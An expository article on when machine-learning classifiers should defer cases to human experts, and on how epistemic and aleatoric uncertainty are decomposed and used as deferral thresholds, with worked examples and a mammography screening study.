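# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as an explanation of a model's decision to defer

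## What does it mean for a model to defer, and why ask what kind of uncertainty lies behind it?

A machine-learning model defers when it passes the decision on a case to someone else, usually a human expert. In medical diagnosis or content moderation, for example, a model can handle routine cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. The uncertainty may be epistemic, arising from too little relevant data, or aleatoric, arising from noise in the outcome given what the model can observe. Explaining which kind led to a deferral may make it more useful to the person who takes over, but this depends on how well the two can be distinguished and what that person can do with the information.

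Breast-cancer screening supplies a concrete case. Dutch researchers built a system that reads a mammogram and produces two numbers: a cancer score from 1 to 100, and a rating of how uncertain that score is. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the examination of a 67-year-old woman with an invasive tumour. The model gave it a cancer score of 40, too low to recall her for further tests. But the uncertainty rating was 0.86, high enough that the system would have passed the images to two radiologists. (The researchers ran the system on old examinations. In the original screening round two radiologists had read the images, and their scores led to her recall.)

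On the half of the data held out for testing, the system deferred 61.9% of examinations. The model and radiologists together found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every examination. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, a trade-press account of the study, adds that a version without the uncertainty rating, which deferred the examinations with the highest cancer scores, had to defer 91.1% to do about as well. Deferral has also been used in live screening, in a prospective trial summarised by cancer.fr (2026). AI cleared the low-risk mammograms and radiologists read the rest. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but the recall rate also rose by 14.8%.

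Suppose a radiologist receives the 67-year-old's images and asks why the model's prediction was uncertain. The system can provide only one uncertainty rating, an entropy that is highest when the predicted chance of cancer is one half. That rating could be high because the image is ambiguous, for example because dense tissue covers the spot, or because the training data included few breasts like this one. RSNA reports that younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain rating, and either cause could contribute to that pattern.

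### Declining at a fixed price

The oldest formal treatment leaves the radiologist out altogether. Under a reject option, a model may decline to predict and pays a fixed cost for doing so, whoever takes over. Chow described the best policy in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and it now carries his name. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it for any loss. Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability of outcome $y$ given the inputs $x$, and $\ell(y,\hat y)$ for the loss from predicting $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$. The lowest expected loss the model can achieve on the case is

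$$r^*(x)=\min_{\hat y}\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(y,\hat y),$$

and the model should decline when $r^*(x)$ exceeds the cost $c$ of declining. At equality either choice will do. The proof is short, as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) points out: the total cost is an average over cases, so one can pick the cheaper action for each case separately.

If a model is choosing between two diagnoses, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, it should answer only when one diagnosis has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses these numbers to show that the exact probability often does not matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. At 0.7, answering has an expected loss of 0.3, which is more than the loss for declining. If the loss for declining is above 0.5, the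 model never declines, because the more probable diagnosis is wrong at most half the time.

$c$ can be hard to state, since a missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time are measured in different units. Franc and colleagues therefore consider two other formulations. The first caps the average loss on the cases the model keeps and maximises coverage, the share of cases it keeps. The second fixes coverage and minimises the loss on the kept cases. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, a threshold on expected loss. Similarly, the Dutch researchers chose thresholds that sent as few examinations as possible to radiologists while holding detection and recall to the standard of double reading.

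Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) criticizes the rule because in real problems they usually are not. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the example above, a model that estimates 0.9 where the truth is 0.7 will keep a case that it should decline. With the true $p(y\mid x)$, the expected loss in Chow's rule comes entirely from noise in the outcome. When an estimate is used instead, uncertainty about the true probabilities also affects the decision, and the formula has no separate term for it.

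### When the expert's skill enters the rule

A fixed penalty for deferring also doesn't reflect that experts are better at some cases than at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced it with the expert's loss on the same case and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at detecting the unpigmented kind. Under a reject option, the model should pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient may do better with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues also prove that when the expert's loss is the same on every case, the training objectives for learning to defer and for the reject option are equivalent for a suitable choice of penalties.

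Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the optimal rule for the case where every error costs the same. Let $M$ be the expert's answer and $Y$ the truth. The model should defer when

$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)\;\le\; P(M=Y\mid x),$$

that is, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. A model that is 60% sure should keep the case if the expert would be right 55% of the time. A model that is 90% sure should give the case up to an expert who would be right 97% of the time. So high uncertainty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good deferral, and any attempt to explain deferrals by uncertainty alone starts with that handicap.

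The model isn't given $P(M=Y\mid x)$, so Mozannar and Sontag learn the deferral rule from records of the expert's past answers, with deferral as one more class that the network can output. They also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their toy example, the expert classifies a majority group perfectly, while the model can draw only straight boundaries. A model trained alone tries to fit everybody and probably separates neither group, but one trained jointly with its deferral rule can leave the majority to the expert and fit the minority. Its poor performance on the cases it defers is then partly by design and need not come from a shortage of data.

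The expert may also know things from a conversation with the patient or an extra test that the model cannot observe. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) note in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* that an expert can therefore outperform even the best possible classifier that uses only the model's inputs.

Recent work relaxes the assumption that the expert is always available and equally good. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model whose human reviewers have limited capacity, and whose deferral policy must learn from feedback that arrives late and only on some cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that standard methods can defer a disproportionate share of the rarer classes. In a study with 226 participants, they found that this imbalance may trigger human biases and worsen decisions. If so, the expert's accuracy depends partly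 on the deferral rule. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) contrasts deferral, where either the model or the human decides, with a design in which the human always decides and the system chooses only what information to show.

### Noise and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which even the best model can give only probabilities of heads and tails. This uncertainty would remain even if one knew the true relation between the inputs and the outcome. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is someone who speaks no Swahili being asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail. That person may be just as unsure as about the coin, but a dictionary would settle it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the relation, so more data or a better model could reduce it. *Generalisation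 of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about what a random draw will turn out to be from uncertainty about which distribution is the relevant one.

The terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the distinction to two notions of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. In risk analysis, Hora (1996) and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) used the terms for two components of the total uncertainty in a model. Senge and colleagues brought the distinction into machine learning in 2014 and applied it to medical decisions, and Kendall and Gal argued for it in deep learning in 2017. The meaning of "epistemic uncertainty" has shifted a little since the term was first used. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares how physicists and machine-learning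 researchers use the term, notes that machine-learning researchers usually mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training.

Whether uncertainty is "reducible" or "irreducible" depends on the model and its inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when one feature is measured but separate cleanly when another is added. The uncertainty in the overlap was aleatoric, and a new measurement removed it. They agree with Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the terms have a clear sense only "within the confines of a model of analysis". This matters more for deferral than for most uses of the distinction, because deferral passes the case to someone who may have other information. A clinician who can order a second test may be able to find out what was noise to the model.

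The distinction between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection is easy to confuse with the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because the two only partly overlap. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) draw it in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still uses both names. Novelty rejection covers cases unlike anything in the training data, which are a typical source of epistemic uncertainty. Ambiguity rejection covers noisy outcomes, but Hendrickx and colleagues also include cases that a model gets wrong because its form is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count uncertainty from that source as epistemic.

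### Many models in place of one

To represent ignorance about the right model, one needs more than one model. The Bayesian approach starts with a prior probability for each candidate model $h$ and reweights the candidates by how well they account for the training data $D$:

$$p(h\mid D)\propto p(h)\,p(D\mid h).$$

The result is the posterior, a probability distribution over the models that remain plausible. When it is concentrated on a few similar models, little epistemic uncertainty is left.

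The usual prediction averages over the posterior, which hides whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Someone who knows that a coin is fair predicts heads with probability one half. So does someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias and spreads belief evenly over every possible bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent who is forced to decide, but hold that it can matter when the agent may refuse, delay or gather information. This seems too hasty for refusal alone, because Chow's rule with a fixed cost uses only the averaged probability and so treats the two coins alike. The source matters when one can gather information, since a few dozen tosses would reveal a good deal about the unknown coin and nothing new about the fair one.

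Computing the exact posterior of a large neural network is infeasible, so engineers often train an ensemble of models for the same task, typically from different random starting points, and use their disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Five networks might each put a patient's chance of relapse at 0.7, agreeing that the outcome is uncertain. They might instead give 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.26, which also average 0.7 but show that the networks disagree about how uncertain the outcome is.

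### Trigger, justification, explanation

If uncertainty can be split in this way, a system might decide when to defer by comparing one of the parts with a threshold. We can judge such a trigger by how many cases the model keeps and how many of those it gets wrong. The mammography system does reasonably well by this test using a single number, without splitting the uncertainty.

Justifying a deferral means showing that handing the case over was a good decision, which under Mozannar and Sontag's rule requires comparing the model with the expert. The Dutch study compared its model with radiologists. Among the uncertain examinations, the model detected a smaller share of cancers than the radiologists did at the same specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). Among the certain ones, the model and the radiologists detected comparable shares, 85.4% and 88.9%. This comparison is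 a decent justification for the policy as a whole, but it doesn't explain why any one image was hard.

An explanation of a deferral should be true of the model and should help the person who takes over, such as a radiologist, decide whether to look again at the same image or order a different one. Splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts can work as a trigger for deferral without meeting either requirement. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) decide when to defer by comparing long-term outcomes, and split the uncertainty only afterwards, to interpret and justify the deferral. But a correct explanation can accompany a bad deferral. The explanation might accurately state that the melanoma model was trained on too few unpigmented tumours, and the patient would still go to a doctor who is worse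 than the model at spotting them.

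## How is uncertainty split into two numbers?

Suppose an ensemble predicts whether a patient will relapse. In case A, every model gives a probability of 0.6. In case B, half the models give 0.95 and the other half give 0.25. The average is 0.6 in both cases, which hides the disagreement in case B.

The usual method is to measure the total uncertainty in the models' average prediction, then calculate how much uncertainty would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right. That remainder is the aleatoric part, and the rest of the total is the epistemic part.

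### Variance

Code a relapse as 1 and no relapse as 0. Let $h$ be a candidate model, $\mu_h$ the mean outcome it predicts and $\sigma_h^2$ the variance around that mean. The mean of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean, so under model $h$ the mean of $y^2$ is $\sigma_h^2+\mu_h^2$. Averaging this over the posterior and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

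$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,D)=\mathbb E_h[\sigma_h^2]+\mathbb E_h[\mu_h^2]-\big(\mathbb E_h[\mu_h]\big)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb E_h[\sigma_h^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_h(\mu_h)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

This is the law of total variance. The first term is the noise variance each model predicts, averaged over the models. The second is the variance of the models' mean predictions. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applied this law to the predictions of Bayesian neural networks.

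A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. In case A, this is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every model, and all of it is aleatoric because the models give the same probability. In case B, the two variances are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and their average, 0.1175, is the aleatoric part. Each model's probability is 0.35 away from the overall mean, so the epistemic part is 0.35² = 0.1225. The two parts again add up to 0.24.

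Variances are in squared units, such as days squared for the length of a hospital stay, and Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots where that is awkward. However, the square roots of the two parts don't add up to the square root of the total. In case B, the roots of the parts are 0.343 and 0.350, while the root of the total is 0.490.

### Entropy

For outcomes that are categories, the more common measure is entropy, $H=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The total is the entropy of the average prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average of the models' own entropies. The difference between them is the mutual information between the outcome and the model:

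$$\underbrace{H(y\mid x,D)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_h\big[H(y\mid x,h)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;h\mid x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

To see why the difference is a sensible measure of ignorance, consider the joint entropy of the outcome and the model. One can count it as the entropy of the model plus what remains of the outcome's once the model is known, or the other way round. Setting the two counts equal and rearranging gives

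$$H(y)-H(y\mid h)=H(h)-H(h\mid y),$$

where $H(y\mid h)$ is the average entropy of the outcome once the model is known. So the amount by which knowing the right model would reduce uncertainty about the outcome equals the amount by which seeing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about the model. In case A, finding out whether this patient relapsed would reveal nothing about which model is right. In case B it would reveal a good deal.

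Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to choose which case to label next. The best choice is the case whose label is expected to give the most information about the model, which is the quantity on the right-hand side. Computing it directly requires a new posterior for each possible label of each candidate case, and then the entropy of a distribution over what may be a huge number of parameters. The left-hand side needs only the entropies of predictions under the existing posterior. They described the cases it selects as those where the average prediction is uncertain but individual models are confident, and named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). Depeweg and colleagues, and Gal and colleagues in the same year, then used the same expression to measure epistemic uncertainty.

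In case A the entropy is 0.971 bits for every model, all of it aleatoric. In case B the total is also 0.971 bits, but the two models' entropies are 0.286 and 0.811 bits. Their average, 0.549 bits, is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.422 bits are epistemic.

Depeweg and colleagues tried the entropy version on a simulated regression problem with noise that varied from place to place and 750 training points, many at the edges and in the centre and few in between. The epistemic part was high where data were scarce, while the total did not identify those regions. In a second simulation, of a system with more complicated dynamics, the epistemic part was highest in the corner where the dynamics were hardest to learn, although the data were scarcest in a different corner. A difficult relation takes more data to learn, so epistemic uncertainty depends on that difficulty as well as on the number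 of similar training cases.

For continuous outcomes, zero aleatoric entropy no longer means there is no aleatoric uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, note that this entropy can be negative and that it changes when the outcome is rescaled. Recording a hospital stay in hours instead of days adds about 4.6 bits to both the total and the aleatoric entropy but leaves the mutual information, the epistemic part, unchanged. The proportion of uncertainty that is epistemic therefore depends on the units. If uncertainty is measured by variance, the proportion is the same in any units, because changing them multiplies both parts by the same factor.

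### Best achievable loss plus regret

Variance and entropy are both special cases of a more general split, which starts from the loss $\ell$ that also appears in Chow's rule. Write $L_h(\hat y)$ for the expected loss of predicting $\hat y$ if model $h$ is right. Someone who knew that $h$ was right would choose the prediction $\hat y_h$ with the lowest $L_h$. Someone who has only the posterior must choose one prediction $\hat y_D$ that does best on average over all the models. The excess, $L_h(\hat y_D)-L_h(\hat y_h)$, is the regret if $h$ is right. It can't be negative, because $\hat y_h$ is by definition the best prediction under $h$. Averaging over the posterior gives

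$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_h[L_h(\hat y_D)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_h[L_h(\hat y_h)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_h[L_h(\hat y_D)-L_h(\hat y_h)]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Franc and Paplham (2025) arrive at this split in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* by asking when a model should decline to predict based on its regret alone. They then derive the terms for three loss functions.

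Under squared loss, the best prediction if $h$ is right is its mean $\mu_h$, and the best prediction overall is the average of these means, $\bar\mu$. The expected loss of $\bar\mu$ under $h$ is $\sigma_h^2+(\mu_h-\bar\mu)^2$. Averaged over $h$, the first term is the aleatoric variance and the second is the variance of the means, which is the law of total variance again.

Under log loss, the prediction is a whole distribution, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If $h$ is right, the best prediction is $h$'s own distribution $p_h$, and its expected loss is the entropy of $p_h$. The regret of using the average distribution $\bar p$ instead is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y p_h(y)\log\big(p_h(y)/\bar p(y)\big)$. In case B, the regret is 0.480 bits if the models at 0.95 are right and 0.364 bits if the models at 0.25 are right. The average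 is 0.422 bits, which is the mutual information found above.

Under 0/1 loss, the prediction is a single category and every error has a loss of 1. In both cases the ensemble predicts a relapse, because 0.6 is more than half. In case A this is wrong with probability 0.4, and no other prediction would do better under any of the models. In case B, if the models at 0.95 are right, the prediction is wrong only 5% of the time and there is no regret. If the models at 0.25 are right, it is wrong 75% of the time, whereas predicting no relapse would be wrong 25% of the time, so the regret is 0.5. Averaging the two possibilities gives an aleatoric part of 0.15 and an epistemic part of 0.25.

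| Loss | Total uncertainty | Epistemic part | Case A: aleatoric + epistemic | Case B: aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Variance of the average prediction | Variance of the models' means | 0.24 + 0 | 0.1175 + 0.1225 |
| Log (bits) | Entropy of the average prediction | Mutual information | 0.971 + 0 | 0.549 + 0.422 |
| 0/1 | 1 minus the highest average probability | Average of each model's highest probability, minus the highest average probability | 0.40 + 0 | 0.15 + 0.25 |

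In every row, the two cases have the same total uncertainty and differ only in how it is split. The epistemic share of case B depends on the loss used: it is 51% under squared loss, 43% under log loss and 63% under 0/1 loss. Telling a doctor that case B was deferred "mainly for lack of data" would therefore be true under squared loss and 0/1 loss but false under log loss.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the decision being made determines which measure to use. Building on DeGroot and Dawid, they define uncertainty as the smallest expected loss a person can achieve given their beliefs. Someone who must name a number and is scored by squared error should then use variance, and someone who must state probabilities and is scored by log loss should use entropy. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic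 Uncertainty*, show how much the result can depend on the loss. In their example, a picture is a cat with probability 0.9, but a model gives 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats (about 0.42 bits) under log loss but zero under 0/1 loss, because the model still picks the more likely animal. The model therefore needs more data if someone will use its probability, but not if they will use only its answer.

The same construction works for any proper scoring rule, meaning a loss that is lowest on average when the reported probabilities are the true ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the expected loss always separates into an entropy, which no predictor can avoid, and a divergence between the prediction and the truth. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) does this for numerical outcomes and calls the terms Bayes risk and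 excess risk. For requests that could be meant in several ways, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) splits the Bayes risk again, into a part that would disappear on average if the person clarified the intent and a part that would remain. Asking a clarifying question could therefore remove some of what looks like noise.

### Averages over possible truths

The aleatoric figure for case B, 0.1175, is an average of two variances. If the models at 0.95 are right, the variance of the outcome is 0.0475, and if those at 0.25 are right, it is 0.1875. Neither group of models predicts a variance of 0.1175 for the patient. Paplhám and colleagues accordingly distinguish the realised regret, which is measured against the true relation, from the expected regret, which is all a learner can compute.

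More data can therefore change the aleatoric part, even though textbooks call it irreducible. If new cases showed that the models at 0.25 were right, the aleatoric entropy in case B would rise from 0.549 to 0.811 bits and the epistemic part would fall to zero. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that, with finite data, the usual aleatoric term is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be poor.

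At the other extreme, 60% of the models in an ensemble are certain of a relapse and 40% are certain of none. The average is still 0.6 and the total is still 0.24, 0.971 bits or 0.40, depending on the measure, but all of it is epistemic. The split depends on which models one considers. Wizgall and colleagues observe that if one considers only deterministic relations possible, the aleatoric part is zero whatever the data look like.

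### When every model is wrong in the same way

Everything so far assumes that the right model is somewhere in the posterior and has an appropriate weight. Wizgall and colleagues drop this assumption. They distinguish the posterior that a learning method actually produces from a reference posterior, which one would get by starting with the correct prior for the problem and updating it exactly on the same training data. The reference posterior describes which relations $f$ remain plausible given the data, regardless of the method used. Posterior risk is the expected loss of the deployed prediction $\hat y$ over those relations:

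$$R(\hat y)=\mathbb E_{f}\,\mathbb E_{y\mid x,f}\big[\ell(y,\hat y)\big].$$

For squared loss it has three parts. If $f$ is the true relation, with mean $\mu_f$ and noise variance $\sigma_f^2$, the expected loss is $\sigma_f^2+(\mu_f-\hat y)^2$. Let $m$ be the average of $\mu_f$ over the reference posterior, and write $\mu_f-\hat y$ as $(\mu_f-m)+(m-\hat y)$. When one squares this and averages over $f$, the cross term vanishes, because $\mu_f-m$ averages to zero. What remains is

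$$R(\hat y)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_f[\sigma_f^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_f(\mu_f)}_{\text{spread of plausible truths}}+\underbrace{(m-\hat y)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}}.$$

The epistemic part is now the sum of the last two terms. The deployment gap is the distance between the prediction one uses and the best prediction the data would support. If the method's posterior equals the reference posterior and the method predicts its mean, the gap is zero and the decomposition reduces to the law of total variance. Under log loss, the gap becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence and the middle term becomes mutual information.

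In case A, every model gives 0.6. If the reference posterior puts half its weight on 0.85 and half on 0.95, its mean is 0.9. The aleatoric part is then 0.0875, the spread of plausible truths is 0.0025 and the deployment gap is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, so the posterior risk is 0.18. The ensemble estimates 0.24 for noise and 0 for ignorance. This errs on the side of caution about the total risk but gets the split wrong. The ensemble's figures imply that a better model could not remove any of the risk, although it could remove half of the posterior risk.

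The ensemble can also underestimate the risk. If every model gives 0.95 but the data support 0.6, the ensemble's total is 0.0475 and the posterior risk is 0.3625. A threshold on either the ensemble's total or its epistemic part would keep that case.

Spread among models can't reveal the gap because it is measured around the models' own average. Shift all their predictions by the same amount and the spread stays exactly as it was, while the gap changes. The running example in Franc and Paplham makes this visible in a formula, although they use it for another purpose. They fit a straight line with known noise variance $v(x)$, and the two parts at input $x$ are

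$$\text{aleatoric}=v(x),\qquad \text{epistemic}=\mathbf x^\top\big(X^\top V^{-1}X+\Lambda^{-1}\big)^{-1}\mathbf x.$$

Here $\mathbf x$ is the input with a 1 appended for the intercept, $X$ holds the training inputs in the same form, $V$ their noise variances and $\Lambda$ the prior variances of the slope and intercept. The epistemic uncertainty doesn't depend on the training outcomes, so it is the same for a line fitted to a curved relation as for one fitted to a straight relation, however poor the fit. As the training set grows, this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though the line still doesn't fit the curve. If the method also had to estimate the noise variance, much of the misfit would raise that estimate and be counted as aleatoric uncertainty.

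Wizgall and colleagues list several sources of the gap, including a model that is too simple, an unsuitable prior, approximations in computing the posterior, and training that stops short of a good solution. If the members of an ensemble share one of these faults, they can agree closely and all be wrong.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reach a similar three-part result by drawing the outcome from the model's own beliefs and scoring the true distribution against it. Under log loss, this yields a bias term plus mutual information and average entropy. The bias term grows when a model gives weight to outcomes that hardly ever happen. The two uncertainty terms can be computed from the model alone, without labels, but the bias term requires the true distribution. As with the deployment gap, the ensemble cannot compute the term that would expose an error its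 members share.

Wizgall and colleagues argue that the definition needs a reference posterior because regret against the actual truth, though it would also expose a biased model, can be small by luck. If the patient's true probability in case B happens to be 0.6, the average prediction has no regret, although nothing in the data could have established that 0.6 was right. Paplhám and colleagues nevertheless test uncertainty estimates against this realised regret, which they approximate from images that many people have labelled. Posterior risk is suited to deciding whether to defer, since it reflects only what one could know at that point, while realised regret is suited to evaluating the decision afterwards.

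Nobody has the reference posterior for real patients, and Wizgall and colleagues offer posterior risk as a target for testing estimates, not as a new way of making them. To calculate it, they kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known priors. Most of the 17 methods they tested this way tracked the spread of plausible truths more closely than they tracked the posterior risk.

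## When does the split justify deferring?

Cases A and B have the same total uncertainty, so a rule based only on the total must treat the two patients alike. A rule based only on the epistemic part can defer case B and keep case A. Each rule is optimal for a different goal, and the choice between them depends on what the person who takes over can do about the uncertainty.

The examples below use 0/1 loss because its values are error rates. In case A, where every model predicts 60%, the aleatoric part is 0.40 and the epistemic part is 0. In case B, where half the models predict 95% and half predict 25%, the aleatoric part is 0.15 and the epistemic part is 0.25.

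### Three thresholds

Chow's rule also applies to a model that has learned from limited data, with the posterior average replacing the true probabilities. The expected loss in the rule then becomes the total uncertainty. If declining carries a fixed loss, the model should decline when the total uncertainty exceeds that loss. If the hospital fixes the coverage instead, a threshold on the total uncertainty also minimises the loss on the kept cases. When the loss for declining is 0.3, the model declines both patients, and when it is 0.5, the model keeps both.

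Franc and Paplham change how the model is penalized. If it answers, the penalty is its regret (its excess loss over the best possible predictor), and if it declines, the penalty is a constant $\delta$. The expected regret, $E(x,D)$, is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. They prove that the best policy is to make the usual Bayesian prediction when $E(x,D)\le\delta$ and to decline otherwise.

The proof has two steps. We first assume that the set of declined cases is fixed. On the remaining cases, the loss of the best possible predictor doesn't depend on our model's answers, so the usual prediction, which minimises expected loss, also minimises regret. We then choose which cases to decline. The expected penalty is $E(x,D)$ for answering and $\delta$ for declining, and, as in the proof of Chow's rule, we can choose the action with the smaller penalty for each case separately. The model therefore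 answers case A whatever the value of $\delta$, and declines case B if $\delta$ is below 0.25.

Franc and Paplham tested the rule in 3,000 simulated trials and averaged the results. In each trial they drew a random cubic curve, sampled noisy training points from it and fitted a Bayesian regression. They compared the threshold on epistemic uncertainty with a threshold on total uncertainty and with a maximum-likelihood fit, which ignores uncertainty about the curve. They scored each method by its average regret on the kept inputs, taken over all levels of coverage. The epistemic threshold had the lowest regret at every training-set size. With few training points, the total threshold did almost as well, because most of the total uncertainty was epistemic. With many points, it behaved like a threshold on noise alone.

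The choice of noise explains the second result. The noise variance rises from about 1.5 at $x=-2$ to 4.1 at $x=2$, so once data are plentiful, the threshold on total uncertainty defers on inputs on the right even if the curve there is well known. The epistemic threshold was expected to win, because the simulation scores the rules by regret and, by the theorem, that threshold minimises regret. It is more informative that the two rules differ only once there is a fair amount of data. A simulation like this can't settle whether regret is the right thing to minimise.

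A hospital might care about both quantities. It could cap the error rate on the cases that the model keeps, and also cap the errors that a better model would have avoided. Paplhám and colleagues look for the rule that keeps the most cases under a cap on average loss and a cap on average regret. They prove that it keeps a case when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A+\lambda\,E\le\tau,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le 1,$$

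where $A$ and $E$ are the true aleatoric and epistemic parts and $\tau$ is a threshold.

The proof puts a price on each cap, $\nu_r$ for loss and $\nu_\gamma$ for regret. Keeping a case adds to coverage, but uses up $A+E$ of the loss budget and $E$ of the regret budget. In suitable units, the case is worth keeping when $\nu_r(A+E)+\nu_\gamma E<1$. Collect the terms in $A$ and $E$, then rescale the inequality until their weights add up to one. The result is the rule above with

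$$\lambda=\frac{\nu_r+\nu_\gamma}{2\nu_r+\nu_\gamma}.$$

A cap that doesn't bind has a price of zero. If only the loss cap binds, $\lambda$ is ½ and the rule is a threshold on the total. If only the regret cap binds, $\lambda$ is 1 and noise drops out. The epistemic part never gets less weight than the aleatoric part, because ignorance counts against both caps and noise against only one. (The theorem assumes that ties have probability zero. Under 0/1 loss many cases can tie, and the best rule may then have to keep a random fraction of them.)

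The choice of $\lambda$ matters more for some datasets than for others. Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem with the heaviest noise at one end and a rapidly oscillating, hard-to-learn curve at the other. When the threshold on total loss and the threshold on regret each rejected a fifth of the inputs, they overlapped on only about two-fifths of the rejected inputs. On most of their real image datasets, though, the true total loss and the true regret ranked the images similarly, so changing $\lambda$ would have little effect on the ranking.

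### What each threshold assumes about the expert

None of these rules mentions the person who takes over, but each makes an assumption about that person. The threshold on the total treats a deferral as equally costly on every case. The epistemic threshold defers when $E>\delta$, which is the same as

$$A+E>A+\delta.$$

The left side is the model's expected loss. The right side is the expected loss of an expert who sees the same inputs as the model and knows the true relation, plus a penalty $\delta$ for deferring. A threshold on the epistemic part is therefore the right rule for deferring to exactly this kind of expert.

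The weighted rule lies in between. Rearranged in the same way, it defers when

$$A+E>\frac{\tau}{\lambda}+\frac{2\lambda-1}{\lambda}\,A,$$

so it suits an expert whose loss is a constant plus some share of the model's noise. At $\lambda=\tfrac23$ that share is one half: the expert can't avoid half of what is noise to the model. The table applies the three rules to cases A and B and to a third patient, for whom every model gives a 50% chance of relapse. The case with the highest score goes to the expert first.

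| $\lambda$ | Assumed loss of the expert | Case A | Case B | Every model at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | The same on every case | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| ⅔ | A constant plus half the noise | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 1 | A constant plus all the noise | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Cases A and B tie only in the first row. The third patient ranks first by total uncertainty but falls behind case B once $\lambda$ passes about 0.58. So choosing a threshold amounts to guessing how good the expert is and on which cases. If we have evidence about the expert, using it directly seems better.

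### Comparing the model with the expert

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state for any loss the rule that Mozannar and Sontag gave for errors of equal cost. Let $L_m(x)$ be the model's expected loss on a case, $L_e(x)$ the expert's, and $c$ the cost of consulting the expert. The model should defer when

$$L_m(x)-L_e(x)\ge c.$$

Suppose the expert sees only what the model sees. In case A, if the models are right that the chance of relapse is 60%, nobody with those inputs can be right more than 60% of the time, so deferring gains nothing and still incurs $c$. In case B, an expert who knows which half of the models is right will be wrong 5% of the time if it is the first half and 25% if it is the second, or 15% on average. The model is wrong 40% of the time, so deferring lowers the error rate by 0.25, which is exactly the epistemic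 part.

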